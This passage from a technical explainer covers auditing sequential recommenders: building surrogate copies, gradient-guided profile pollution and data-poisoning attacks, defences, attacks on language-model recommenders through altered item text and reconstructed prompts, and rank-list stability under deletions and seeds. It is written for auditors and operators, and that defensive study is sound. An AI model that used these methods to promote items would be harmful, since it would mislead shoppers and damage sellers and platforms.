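| SASRec, Beauty | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.125 | 0.357 |

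The victims in the two papers had similar recall, but differences in training or in how queries were counted could explain some of the gaps. With autoregressive data, the larger budget adds an average of 0.08 for NARM and 0.20 for SASRec. A limit of 1,000 queries would therefore hinder an attacker much less if the victim and surrogate were both NARM than if they were both SASRec.

The query budget may also affect which data works best. For NARM on Beauty, random data does worse than autoregressive data with 1,000 queries but better with 5,000. If each query is a history of 50 items, 1,000 random histories include about 60% of the Beauty catalogue, and 5,000 include about 99%. Autoregressive histories gain less coverage from extra queries because the victim keeps recommending the same products.

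An auditor who has collected 5,000 histories and their lists from one recommender can draw this curve without sending more queries. The auditor trains separate surrogates on the first 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on, then compares each with the victim on the same set of real histories. The curve shows where more queries stop improving agreement. Yue and colleagues instead looked for the smallest budget at which the copy is close enough to design attacks that work on the victim. Finding that budget requires testing the attacks.

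## Testing whether attacks built on the surrogate carry over

An attack designed on a surrogate is a threat only if it also works on the victim, which researchers call transfer. An auditor tests for transfer by running the attack on the victim and checking how far the target item moves up the victim's rankings.

The surrogate helps because the attacker can see everything inside it. One calculation gives the gradient, which shows how much the target's score would rise or fall if any number in any item's vector changed slightly. The attacker can repeat this for as many histories as they like without querying the victim.

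### From a gradient to a real item

A gradient describes small changes, but a shopper's history is made up of whole items, and there is nothing halfway between a stove and a lantern. Yue and colleagues' 2021 attacks therefore use the gradient to work out what an ideal item would look like, then search the catalogue for real items that resemble it.

For profile pollution, they add items to the end of a history one at a time. The program puts the target itself in the new place as a placeholder. It then computes ∇, the gradient of −log p with respect to the placeholder's vector e, where p is the surrogate's probability that the target comes next. Moving against the gradient raises p, so the ideal vector is

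e′ = e − ε · sign(∇),

where sign(∇) replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, and ε is the step size, set to 1 in the experiments.

Suppose the target is the head torch, with the vector (1.0, 1.0), and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.1). The signs are −1 and +1, so e′ is (2.0, 0.0). No item in the shop has that vector. The program compares directions using cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

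| Item | Vector | Cosine similarity to e′ |
|---|---|---|
| Water filter | (1.0, 0.7) | 0.82 |
| Head torch | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.71 |
| Map | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| Rucksack | (0.7, 0.9) | 0.61 |
| Paperback | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.45 |

The water filter is the closest match, but the program tries each of the ten closest items in the surrogate and keeps the one that gives the target the highest score. This check matters because a step of 1 in every entry may be too large for the gradient to predict its effect on the score reliably.

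The added items can include the target, as long as it never appears twice in a row. In an example that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, three of the first five films added by the 2021 method are the target. Some of the effect may therefore come simply from giving the model a history in which the user has already chosen the target.

### Why poisoning uses the opposite items

For data poisoning, Yue and colleagues build fake histories in which every other item is a target. They use the gradient to help choose the items in between. This time the program picks at random from the ten items *least* similar to e′, so in the example it would favour the paperback over the water filter.

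The choice is reversed because poisoning retrains the victim to learn something new, while pollution leaves it unchanged and so needs items after which it already tends to recommend the target. If a model trains with cross-entropy, the gradient of its loss with respect to the target's score is p − 1, where p is the probability it gives the target. If the model already gives the head torch a probability of 0.40 after a water filter, a training example with that pair pushes the torch's score up with a strength of 0.60. If the probability after a paperback is only 0.01, the strength is 0.99. A model retrained to recommend head torches after paperbacks may recommend them after almost any item.

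### How well the attacks worked

Yue and colleagues promoted 25 target items of varying popularity. In the pollution tests, they added ten items to every user's history on MovieLens-1M, about 6% of the average history length. They added two items to every history on Steam (15% of the average length) and Beauty (22%).

In the poisoning tests, the fake users numbered 1% of the real ones, which meant 60, 3,345 and 402 users. The table gives the target's average NDCG@10 over NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec victims:

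| Dataset | Before | After pollution | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.064 | 0.880 | 0.089 |
| Steam | 0.070 | 0.381 | 0.081 |
| Beauty | 0.066 | 0.324 | 0.240 |

The paper gives the Steam pollution and Beauty poisoning results as averages. The other results are averages of its figures for popular, middling and rare targets, weighted 20%, 60% and 20%. This weighting closely reproduces the published averages.

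The evaluation again uses only 100 random items, so a game ranked 600th of Steam's 13,046 for every user would average about 0.39 without reaching any user's actual top ten. An operator should also count how often the target enters the list the shop displays.

To measure transfer, Yue and colleagues repeated the pollution attack using the victim's own weights in place of the surrogate's. For NARM, the surrogate attack reached 94.8% of that result on MovieLens-1M, 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty. These percentages appear to compare final scores, which include the target's score before the attack. Comparing only the increases gives roughly 94%, 61% and 45%.

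In poisoning, by contrast, the surrogate's weights worked about as well as the victim's own. Yue and colleagues suggest that the method of generating fake profiles limits the attack more than the surrogate's fidelity does. This is plausible because half of each fake profile consists of targets regardless of which model chooses the rest, and a large catalogue offers many items that are about equally unrelated to a target.

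A successful poisoning test is weak evidence that copying the victim was dangerous, because some poisoning attacks need no surrogate. One of the baselines, RandAlter, simply alternates targets with random items. Yue and colleagues' method beat RandAlter, and only the difference between their results can be credited to the surrogate.

The figure "1% of users" can also understate the amount of fake data. If each fake Beauty user has 50 interactions, as elsewhere in the experiments, the 402 users add 20,100 interactions, nearly 6% of the log. Each target then gets about 400 new interactions, compared with an average of 6.5 per product in the dataset. By the same calculation, each Steam target gets over 3,000, about ten times the average for a game, yet Steam's scores hardly moved. The volume of fake data alone therefore doesn't explain why Beauty was so much easier to poison.

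The victim was retrained only once per test, and some of the changes are so small that they could be due to chance. For example, the score of popular films under NARM went from 0.202 to 0.205. An auditor should retrain the victim several times with different random seeds, both with and without the fake profiles, to measure how much the target's rank varies with the seed alone.

### Popular and rare targets

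Yue and colleagues conclude that pollution works best on popular items, while poisoning is more helpful for less popular ones. They point to percentage gains from poisoning of 30.8% for popular targets, over 300% for middling ones and over 1,000% for rare ones. Here are the average scores behind those percentages, over all nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Target | Before | After pollution | After poisoning |
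|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (top 20% of items) | 0.260 | 0.805 | 0.340 |
| Middling | 0.024 | 0.503 | 0.099 |
| Rare (bottom 20%) | 0.004 | 0.330 | 0.048 |

Rare targets gained the least from both attacks in absolute terms. They start so close to zero that almost any rise is a huge percentage, so pollution improved them by more than 8,000%.

However, the attacks differ on Beauty. Pollution left NARM's rare targets near zero (0.002 before and 0.001 after), while poisoning raised them to 0.086. For BERT4Rec, pollution raised them to 0.010 and poisoning to 0.036. A likely reason is that these victims had been trained on too few interactions with a rare product to learn when to recommend it. Poisoning can change what the model has learned about the product because it retrains the model on fake interactions, whereas pollution only adds two items to a history.

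SASRec is the exception, because pollution raised its rare Beauty targets from 0.009 to 0.557, while poisoning raised them only to 0.235. An operator therefore can't assume that rarity protects an item, and should test popular and rare targets separately.

### Does high agreement predict transfer?

It seems natural to expect a closer copy to produce better attacks. The published results allow a rough test of this. In the table, each cell gives the surrogate's Agreement@10 (its overlap with the victim's top ten), followed by the target's NDCG@10 after pollution:

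| Victim and surrogate | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.747 / 0.879 | 0.722 / 0.378 | 0.425 / 0.194 |
| SASRec | 0.662 / 0.874 | 0.702 / 0.532 | 0.357 / 0.610 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.593 / 0.886 | 0.667 / 0.234 | 0.291 / 0.169 |

On MovieLens-1M, agreement differs by 0.15 between the best and worst surrogates, but the attacks work almost equally well. On Beauty, the SASRec surrogate agrees with its victim less than the NARM surrogate does, yet its attack gives the target a score three times as high. The NARM surrogates for MovieLens-1M and Steam agree with their victims about equally, but the attack is far more successful on MovieLens-1M, where it adds ten items, than on Steam, where it adds two.

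These comparisons reflect both how well the attack transfers and how easy the victim is to manipulate. Dividing the NARM results by the published percentages roughly separates the two. On Beauty, an attacker with NARM's own weights would have reached about 0.35, well below the 0.61 that a mediocre surrogate achieved against SASRec. The choice of victim architecture therefore made more difference on this dataset than replacing the surrogate with a perfect copy would have.

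Even the transfer percentages don't follow agreement closely. Between MovieLens-1M and Steam, agreement for NARM falls by only 0.025, but the share of the effect that transfers falls by 29 percentage points. Between Steam and Beauty, agreement falls by 0.297, but the share falls by only 11 points. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that an auditor can't judge the risk of attack from agreement alone.

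The mismatch arises because agreement measures how much the models' top tens overlap for ordinary histories. An attack depends on how the victim responds to unusual items and where it ranks the target, which may normally be thousands of places down. Two models can share most of their top ten and still react differently when someone adds an unusual item to a history.

Better copies seem to help a little. In their 2026 attack, Zhang and colleagues changed how the surrogate learns from ranked lists, which raised Agreement@10 for BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M from 0.581 to 0.631. With the new surrogate, their attack success rate rose from 0.817 to 0.837. With the old surrogate, using historical logs to choose items that often occur with the target raised the success rate only to 0.819. An auditor therefore probably loses little by leaving out the logs to keep the test data-free.

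Zhang and Liu, using a few real histories, and Zhao and colleagues, using a language-model shopper, both improved the surrogate's agreement with the original recommender. Neither group tried attacks with the resulting surrogates, so their work doesn't settle whether such attacks carry over.

An operator can measure transfer directly because it has the victim's weights. On a frozen copy of the recommender, it compares the target's rank after three versions of the attack: one designed on the surrogate, one designed with the victim's own weights, and a control that alternates the target with random items. Suppose the target's NDCG@10 is 0.35 with the surrogate, 0.50 with the victim's weights and 0.20 with the control. Since the control reaches 0.20 without any model, the surrogate provides (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.50 − 0.20), or half, of what full access would add. Dividing 0.35 by 0.50 without subtracting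 the control would overstate transfer as 70%.

### Replacing items instead of adding them

An attacker might also change items already in the history. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, replaced at most two items in each MovieLens-1M history and one in each history from four other datasets. They gave the attacker the victim's weights, so their results show how vulnerable the models are but not whether the attack would transfer from a surrogate.

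The method again starts from a gradient on the item vectors. The length of the gradient at each place in the history shows how sensitive the target's score is to the item there. If the lengths for tent, sleeping bag, stove and lantern are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the program replaces the stove. It shifts the stove's vector against the signs of the gradient and takes the real item closest in direction, but only from items whose cosine similarity to the stove is at least 0.5. In symbols, the attack looks for the history x′ that minimises

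−log p(target | x′),

subject to the limits on the number of replacements and on similarity.

Yue, Zeng and colleagues also propose two defences, both of which change how the recommender trains:

- **Dirichlet neighbourhood sampling** replaces half the items in each training history with random blends of similar items. The stove might become 70% gas canister and 30% lantern, for example. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that add up to 1. The model learns to give sensible recommendations even when an item's vector is slightly off.
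- **Adversarial training with mixed representations** looks for harmful blends instead of random ones. It starts with 100% stove, then uses the gradient three times to shift the blend towards whatever items increase the model's error most. The model trains on both the original and the altered history. This takes more computation, because it has to search for a new blend each time.

The table shows the target's NDCG@10 before the attack and how much the attack raised it, averaged over NARM, SASRec, BERT4Rec and Locker, a transformer that gives extra weight to nearby items. LastFM contains music listening histories, and MovieLens-20M is a larger set of film ratings.

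| Dataset | Before | Rise, no defence | Rise, Dirichlet | Rise, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.068 | 0.111 | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.076 | 0.174 | 0.138 | 0.124 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.092 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| LastFM | 0.103 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Steam | 0.091 | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

Replacing a single item more than doubled the average score on Beauty. Over all 20 combinations of model and dataset, Dirichlet sampling reduced this rise in score by about 32% and adversarial training by about 40%. The paper's claim of reductions above 50% on multiple datasets holds for some individual models, but when the four models are averaged, the reduction exceeds 50% only on LastFM.

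Adversarial training had little effect on accuracy. Average NDCG@10 on unaltered histories fell from 0.601 to 0.576 for NARM and changed by less than 0.01 for the other three models. The training protected popular targets least, even though they are the easiest to promote. It reduced the rise by 27.0% for the most popular third of items, 58.2% for the middle third and 73.8% for the least popular third. Yue, Zeng and colleagues suggest that popular items are more vulnerable because they have more neighbours, which gives the attacker more substitutes to choose from.

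These results are harder to interpret because the similarity limit depends on the model's own item vectors, which both defences change. The attacker may therefore have fewer permitted substitutes against a defended model, which would reduce the measured rise even if the model were no less sensitive to the same replacement. An auditor can check this by running one fixed set of replacements on the defended and undefended models, alongside attacks designed separately for each.

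### When the surrogate has a different architecture

Yue and colleagues tested copying a recommender into a surrogate with a different architecture in 2021, but they give no attack results for these mismatched pairs. Later work on poisoning suggests that a mismatch can weaken an attack considerably.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, first demonstrate the problem with an existing attack called RevAdv. It designs fake users on a matrix-factorisation model, WRMF, and aims to promote five random films in MovieLens-1M. The attacker has the real interaction data, so no querying is involved. The table shows how much the targets' hit rate in the top ten rose when different recommenders trained on the poisoned data:

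| Victim | Rise in hit rate |
|---|---|
| WRMF, same as the surrogate | 32% |
| LightGCN | 22% |
| SGL, another graph model | 18% |
| BPR, trained on pairs of items | 16% |

Between half and about two-thirds of the effect carried over. This is consistent with the 2021 finding that poisoning attacks built on surrogates work as well as attacks built on the victim's own weights, since the surrogates in that work appear to have shared the victim's architecture. Together, these results suggest that for poisoning, knowing the type of model may matter more than copying a particular model closely.

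Xie and colleagues propose to design the fake data for the worst nearby model instead of for a single surrogate. If θ is the surrogate's parameters after training on the poisoned data, their method, SharpAP, chooses the fake data that minimises

max L(θ + Δ), over all Δ no larger than ε,

where L is low when the targets rank highly. The program repeatedly trains the surrogate, shifts its parameters in the direction that hurts the attack most, and improves the fake data against that shifted version. Fake data that still works after the shift should depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities.

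Xie and colleagues report that this significantly improves transfer. They argue theoretically that improving the attack on the worst possible victim also lowers an upper limit on the attack's average loss over all victims. In practice, though, the program searches only among slightly altered copies of the surrogate, and no small change turns a matrix-factorisation model into a graph model. Experiments therefore have to test whether the limit holds for other architectures. An audit should try surrogates from several families, since an attack that fails when built on one surrogate may succeed when built on another.

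*Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025) calls large-scale querying impractical and instead trains its surrogate on publicly available interactions. An operator whose reviews or ratings are public should include this kind of surrogate in its tests, because limiting queries would not stop an attacker from building one.

### Recommenders built on language models

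Some newer recommenders give a language model the user's history as text and ask it to predict the user's next choice. An attacker can then try to influence the wording as well as the interactions, for example by changing the target item's description.

Text may transfer more easily than item numbers. Item vectors have meaning only within one recommender, but language models all learn from ordinary language, so two of them may react to the same phrase in similar ways. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that malicious item texts do transfer between models and tasks, and that existing defences have limited effect against data poisoning. *DrunkAgent* (2025), an attack on recommenders that act as language-model agents, is explicitly designed to transfer. It optimises the target item's text on a surrogate that differs from the victim, partly to avoid querying the victim often.

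The attacker may also not know the instructions given to the recommender's language model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, try to reconstruct them. Their attacker knows some real interactions and can make a limited number of queries. The attacker uses a language model to propose instructions that might explain the observed choices, then to combine and rewrite the best candidates until their scores stop improving. To train the surrogate, the attacker slightly alters the known histories and asks the victim for a recommendation for each. The attacker then uses the surrogate to guide changes to the target's text and the fake interaction histories.

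The reconstruction may not copy the victim closely. The method's formula scores a candidate instruction by how well it helps the surrogate predict what users really chose next, not by how well the surrogate agrees with the victim. The search may therefore find instructions that work well for recommending but are quite different from the operator's. The attack can still succeed without recovering the hidden instructions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report that it promotes unpopular items better than competing methods, but this doesn't show that the attacker recovered them.

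A single transferred attack may also be too easy a test for a defence. *GuardAgent* (2026), a system for detecting promotion attacks on these recommenders, assumes that attackers can query the victim repeatedly and improve their attempts. An auditor can do the same with a fixed limit on queries, starting from the attack designed on the surrogate. The fewer additional queries the auditor needs to promote the target, the more useful the surrogate was.

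## Measuring how far recommendations move when one interaction changes

Recommendations can also change without an attack. Suppose a customer asks the outdoor shop to erase one old purchase, and the shop retrains its recommender on the remaining data. Other customers may then see different lists, even though their own histories haven't changed. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure the difference.

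### Change one record and retrain

The test has four steps:

1. Train the recommender on the original data and save its ranked list for every test case.
2. Change one interaction in the training data by deleting it, replacing its item or inserting a new one.
3. Train again from the same initial weights and with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.
4. Compare the old and new lists for each test case, and average the similarities.

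The result is called Rank List Sensitivity, or RLS. For N test cases with old lists Aᵢ and new lists Bᵢ,

RLS = (1/N) · Σ sim(Aᵢ, Bᵢ),

where sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. Despite the name, a higher RLS means a more stable recommender.

By default, the code that Oh and colleagues released uses the last 10% of each user's interactions as test cases. A user with 200 interactions therefore has ten times as much weight in the average as one with 20. An auditor who wants to weight users equally can average the results for each user first, then average across users.

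The test is expensive because every change needs a full retraining. Trying ten deletions takes eleven training runs, including the original.

Fixing the seed doesn't always isolate the effect of the deletion. If the program shuffles individual interactions before each pass through the data, removing one row can change the order of all the others, so the second model trains on different batches from the start. Replacing an item avoids this because the number of rows stays the same. For a deletion, the auditor can leave the row in place but give it no weight in the loss and hide it from the model's inputs.

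Training twice on the original data with the same seed also helps. Graphics processors sometimes add numbers in a varying order, so runs with identical settings can end with slightly different weights. If these two runs produce different lists, some of the movement in the main test is not caused by the change in the data.

### Why accuracy hides the movement

Oh and colleagues tested an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. They measured its accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the item the user actually chose. Changing one interaction changed the recommendation lists, but mean reciprocal rank fell only from 0.8250 to 0.8241.

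Mean reciprocal rank, like Recall@5 and NDCG@5 in the earlier camper example, depends on the position of only one item per list. An average of 0.825 means that item ranked first in at least 65% of test cases, because any lower position contributes 1/2 or less.

Gains and losses also cancel out. If the right item drops from first to second for one customer and rises from second to first for another, the average stays the same while both lists change.

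### Two ways to compare lists

Oh and colleagues use two similarities. **Top-K Jaccard similarity** ignores order and divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose the camper's top five changes like this:

| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head torch | Water filter |
| 2 | Water filter | Head torch |
| 3 | Rucksack | Rucksack |
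| 4 | Map | Paperback |
| 5 | Paperback | Socks |

The lists share four items and contain six distinct items between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. Agreement@5, the overlap used earlier to compare surrogates with victims, would be 4/5, or 0.80. If two lists of equal length share a fraction a of their items, their Jaccard similarity is a/(2 − a). A Jaccard similarity of 0.5 therefore means the lists share two-thirds of their items.

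**Rank-Biased Overlap (RBO)** gives more weight to the top of the list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for rankings that may be incomplete or share only some items, such as the results of two search engines. It first works out the agreement A_d, the share of items in common among the first d on each list, and then takes a weighted sum over all depths:

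RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · A_d, for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The persistence p sets how quickly the weights fall. With p = 0.9, the first ten depths carry 65% of the total weight. For the camper's lists, the sum goes as follows:

| Depth | Items in common | Agreement | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
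| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.052 |

The contributions add up to 0.28, out of a maximum of 0.41 for two identical five-item lists. The lists are therefore more similar than 0.28 would suggest on a scale from 0 to 1. The maximum is below 1 because the formula is defined for lists that continue, but the sum stops at depth 5. In general, the highest possible score for lists of k items is 1 − p^k, which is 0.65 for ten items and 0.88 for 20.

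Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, therefore propose Finite RBO, which rescales the score to run from 0 to 1:

FRBO = (RBO@k − min) / (max − min),

where RBO@k is the sum up to depth k, and min and max are its lowest and highest possible values. The minimum is 0 unless k is more than half the size of the catalogue. In a shop with only eight items, for instance, any two lists of five must share at least two. For an ordinary catalogue, the formula reduces to RBO@k divided by 1 − p^k. The camper's lists then score 0.28/0.41, or 0.68.

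The low maximum comes from cutting off the sum, although Betello and colleagues present it as a limitation of RBO itself. Webber and colleagues already offered a remedy in the original RBO paper. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that the paper derived upper and lower bounds for incomplete lists and an estimate called RBO_EXT, which is the score researchers usually report. RBO_EXT assumes that agreement at the last visible depth continues indefinitely, so it adds A_k · p^k to the sum. This gives the camper's lists 0.28 + 0.80 × 0.59 = 0.75, and identical lists always score 1. Depending on which items come after the fifth, the RBO of the full rankings could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.87.

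Finite RBO is simpler for a shop that shows five items because it uses only what customers see. RBO_EXT suits an auditor who wants to estimate how similar longer rankings are from their first few places. Neither is needed for complete rankings of a large catalogue, because the sum is then missing almost no weight.

Ties can distort all of these measures. If a model gives several items the same score and the program sorts them by item number, they appear in the same order on both lists, which makes the model look more stable. Corsi and Urbano compared search rankings with ties broken by document number and at random. In 10% of cases, the choice changed RBO by more than the usual rounding to two decimals would. They provide versions of RBO that handle ties directly. Auditors are especially likely to need these when comparing popularity-based recommenders, since many rare products have the same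 number of sales.

### What one random deletion does

When Oh and colleagues deleted one randomly chosen interaction and retrained the model, rank-biased overlap (RBO) was mostly between 0.75 and 0.95. They conclude that changing one interaction by one user can drastically alter all users' recommendations.

One is that small differences build up during training. If the deleted record is the camper's paperback, the batch that contained it now produces a slightly different update to the model's weights. The next batch starts from those weights, so its update differs too, even though its data is unchanged. The differences spread and grow over many passes through the data.

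The other reason is that training rewards the model for ranking the right item highly, but not for putting the remaining items in any particular order. If the camper bought the rucksack next, nothing in that example favours the map over the paperback, so their order can easily change when the weights do. This also fits the steady mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on the position of the right item, the same position that training tries to improve.

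Neither explanation depends on what the deleted record contained. A different order of batches, or even a rounding difference early in training, could start the same process. A low RLS therefore doesn't show that the deleted record was important to the lists that changed.

### A reference point that doesn't fit the formula

Whether 0.75 is a large change depends on what unrelated rankings would score. Oh and colleagues put that score at about 0.5, but their formula gives a much lower number.

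Two random rankings of the same n items have an expected agreement of d/n at depth d, just as two unrelated top-ten lists of MovieLens films had 10/3,416. Putting this into the formula gives

(1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · d/n ≈ 1 / (n · (1 − p)).

With 1,000 items and p = 0.9, the value is 0.01. Raising p to 0.99 spreads the weight much further down the ranking, but the value is still only about 0.10.

The figure of 0.5 instead fits a calculation that gives every depth the same weight. The average of d/n over all depths from 1 to n is (n + 1)/(2n), which is 0.5005 for 1,000 items. So either the published scores use the weighted formula and the stated reference point is wrong, or the scores come from something closer to an unweighted average.

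The README for the released code doesn't settle this, because it describes no setting that controls p or the weighting. Anyone who runs the code can check by giving the similarity function two random orderings of 1,000 items. A result near 0.01 means the weighting follows the formula, and one near 0.5 means all depths count about equally.

The difference between rank-biased overlap (RBO) and an unweighted average overlap matters most for the items customers see. Suppose retraining swaps a customer's top ten items with those ranked 11th to 20th and leaves the other 980 in place. With p = 0.9, RBO falls to 0.25. The unweighted average over all 1,000 depths is still 0.99, because the first ten depths make up only 1% of it.

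If the published scores are weighted, scores from 0.75 to 0.95 correspond to moderate changes near the top of the list. The camper's lists differ by a swap at the top and one new item, and their estimated RBO is 0.75. Swapping only the second and third items in an otherwise identical ranking gives 0.955. "Drastically" would be a strong word for changes of this size, though many customers would notice the larger ones.

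If the scores are unweighted, 0.75 is halfway between the scores for identical and random lists. The catalogue as a whole would then have been heavily reordered, but the score would tell us almost nothing about the displayed items. Until someone reruns the test, the published values are safer for comparing deletions within the study than for judging how much a shop's customers would notice. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting Jaccard similarity and Finite RBO for the number of items the shop displays, along with the scores for two random lists.

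### How much a new seed changes

The test holds the seed fixed, but an operator who retrains a recommender may use a new one each time. The effect of one deletion should therefore be compared with the difference between two training runs that use the same data but different seeds.

In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) tested three kinds of matrix factorisation, which scores an item by the inner product of a user vector and an item vector. They trained ten copies of each model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, and compared the top-ten lists. Average Jaccard similarity ranged from 0.78, for BPR-MF on MovieLens-1M, down to 0.05, for Funk-MF on the BookCrossing book ratings, where two copies' lists shared on average no more than about one item in ten.

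The vectors start with random values, and training updates them each time their user or item comes up. Popular items receive many updates, which gradually erase the effect of the starting values, while items with few interactions keep more of their random start. Consistent with this, Gabbolini and colleagues found that the vectors of less popular items were less stable.

They also report that more than half of the recommended items changed on three of their five datasets, because Jaccard similarity there was below about 0.5. This overstates the change in some cases. If every user's two lists had a similarity of 0.49, the lists would still share about two-thirds of their items. An average similarity below 1/3 guarantees that more than half changed, and five of the 15 combinations of model and dataset had averages that low.

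Sequential recommenders show a similar pattern. Betello and colleagues trained two of them twice on the same data with different seeds. One was SASRec, and the other was GRU4Rec, a recurrent network. They compared the top 20 items on two sets of film ratings and two sets of Foursquare check-ins, which record visits to places such as cafés and stations. The last two columns give the largest change in any of four accuracy measures:

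| Dataset | SASRec, Jaccard / FRBO | GRU4Rec, Jaccard / FRBO | SASRec, accuracy change | GRU4Rec, accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.489 / 0.466 | 0.413 / 0.337 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.569 / 0.549 | 0.347 / 0.311 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Foursquare New York | 0.273 / 0.398 | 0.083 / 0.110 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Foursquare Tokyo | 0.267 / 0.418 | 0.165 / 0.210 | 1.4% | 4.7% |

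For GRU4Rec in New York, no accuracy measure changed by more than 0.6%, but the two versions shared at most about three of their top 20 places. Each result comes from a single pair of seeds, so the values may vary. All eight are far below 1.

These scores are much lower than the 0.75 to 0.95 for a single deletion. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, datasets and list lengths, and the weighting in the deletion study is uncertain. Still, it suggests that a new seed can change lists much more than deleting one record with the seed fixed. The effect of even a large data change can be hard to distinguish from that of a new seed. When Betello and colleagues kept the seed but removed the ten oldest items from every New York training history, GRU4Rec's FRBO was 0.105, compared with 0.110 for a new seed and complete data.

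Yue and colleagues' SASRec surrogate, trained without any of the real data, may have matched its victim about as closely as the same victim retrained with a new seed would. On MovieLens-1M, the surrogate shared 66% of the victim's top ten. The Jaccard similarity of 0.569 for SASRec under seed variation on the same dataset means that the two versions shared, on average, between 57% and 73% of their top 20. These numbers aren't strictly comparable because the list lengths and training settings differ. An auditor can check this directly by comparing the surrogate's Agreement@10 with that of a retrained victim.

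### Equally accurate models that disagree

The same thing happens outside recommenders. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes predictive multiplicity, in which many models with nearly the same accuracy, together called the Rashomon set, make conflicting predictions for the same cases. A lender's model might reject an applicant whom an equally accurate model would accept, and the applicant could reasonably ask why the lender used the first.

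A recent example comes from drug discovery, where a model ranks molecules by how likely they are to act on a given protein, or proteins by how likely a given molecule is to act on them. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the training seed, using a catalogue of 468 molecules and 469 proteins. The top-ten lists from two versions of the model shared an average of 2.2 molecules or 1.9 proteins, while two random lists would share about 0.2.

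In *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026), breaking ties differently within a single model left about 9.94 of the ten items unchanged, so ties can't explain the disagreement between seeds. Test performance was similar across seeds, and on a separate panel with known outcomes, no seed was clearly better at finding molecules or proteins that worked. Researchers who trained the model once would therefore have sent quite different candidates to the laboratory depending on the seed, with no good reason to prefer one set.

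A shop has less at stake, and a changed list isn't necessarily worse. If the map and the compass suit the camper equally well, it hardly matters which the shop recommends. The seller of the map may care more, because a new random seed could remove the map from thousands of lists for no reason anyone could explain.

Accuracy isn't always stable across seeds either. *Performance Comparison of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms based on GNNs* (2023) tests recommenders that predict the next click from the current visit, using many seeds for each. On one dataset, FLCSP's mean reciprocal rank ranged from 0.159 to 0.250, so the best seed scored 57% higher than the worst. These are the extremes of a large search, and most pairs of seeds would differ less. But an operator can't assume that two training runs with the same data and settings are equally accurate.

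### Separating the deletion from the retraining

An audit can measure both effects with the same models. The auditor trains several versions on the original data and several on the changed data, using the same set of seeds for both, and then makes four comparisons:

| Training data | Seeds | Use of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Check for hardware noise, which should leave the score at or near 1 |
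| One record changed | Same | Measure RLS |
| Same | Different | Measure ordinary variation between training runs |
| One record changed | Different | Measure the combined effect of the change and a new seed |

Suppose the average Finite RBO is 0.85 for a deletion with the same seed, 0.55 for a new seed alone and 0.54 for both together. A customer whose list changed after retraining would have little reason to blame the deletion, because a new seed alone would have changed it almost as much. If the deletion with the same seed also scored about 0.55, removing the record would be changing lists about as much as a new seed does.

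The number of training runs matters more than the number of comparisons between them. Ten seeds give 45 pairs of models trained on the same data, but each model appears in nine pairs, so one unusual model affects nine scores. The auditor should therefore estimate uncertainty from the ten runs rather than treat the 45 scores as independent.

An average over all customers can also hide a consistent effect on a few. If deleting one lantern purchase always lowers the lantern's rank for campers, random changes elsewhere may obscure this in the overall score. To find it, the auditor can average the lantern's rank for each camper over all the seeds, once with the purchase and once without. Averaging tends to cancel out the random movements but preserves a consistent change.

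An operator that updates yesterday's weights instead of training from scratch should run the comparisons by updating those weights too. The lists may then differ less than they did in these experiments, because both runs start from the same trained model and there is less training during which the deletion or the seed can change the results.

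## Finding the changes that disturb recommendations most

Random deletions show how recommendations respond to ordinary errors, but an operator may also want to know how much damage one badly placed change could do. The Foursquare check-ins that Oh and colleagues used include about 173,000 training interactions. Testing the deletion of each one would require a separate retraining, which at ten minutes per run would take more than three years in total. Oh and colleagues therefore propose CASPER (cascade-based perturbation), which uses the log to choose one interaction and needs only two training runs, one before the change and one after.

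### Counting what each interaction can reach

CASPER assumes that a change to one interaction affects later ones by the same user or with the same item. It works in four steps:

1. Link each interaction to the same user's next interaction.
2. Link it also to the next interaction with the same item, whoever made it.
3. From each interaction with no incoming link, follow the links forward and count everything they reach, including the starting point.
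4. Change the interaction with the highest count, for example by deleting it.

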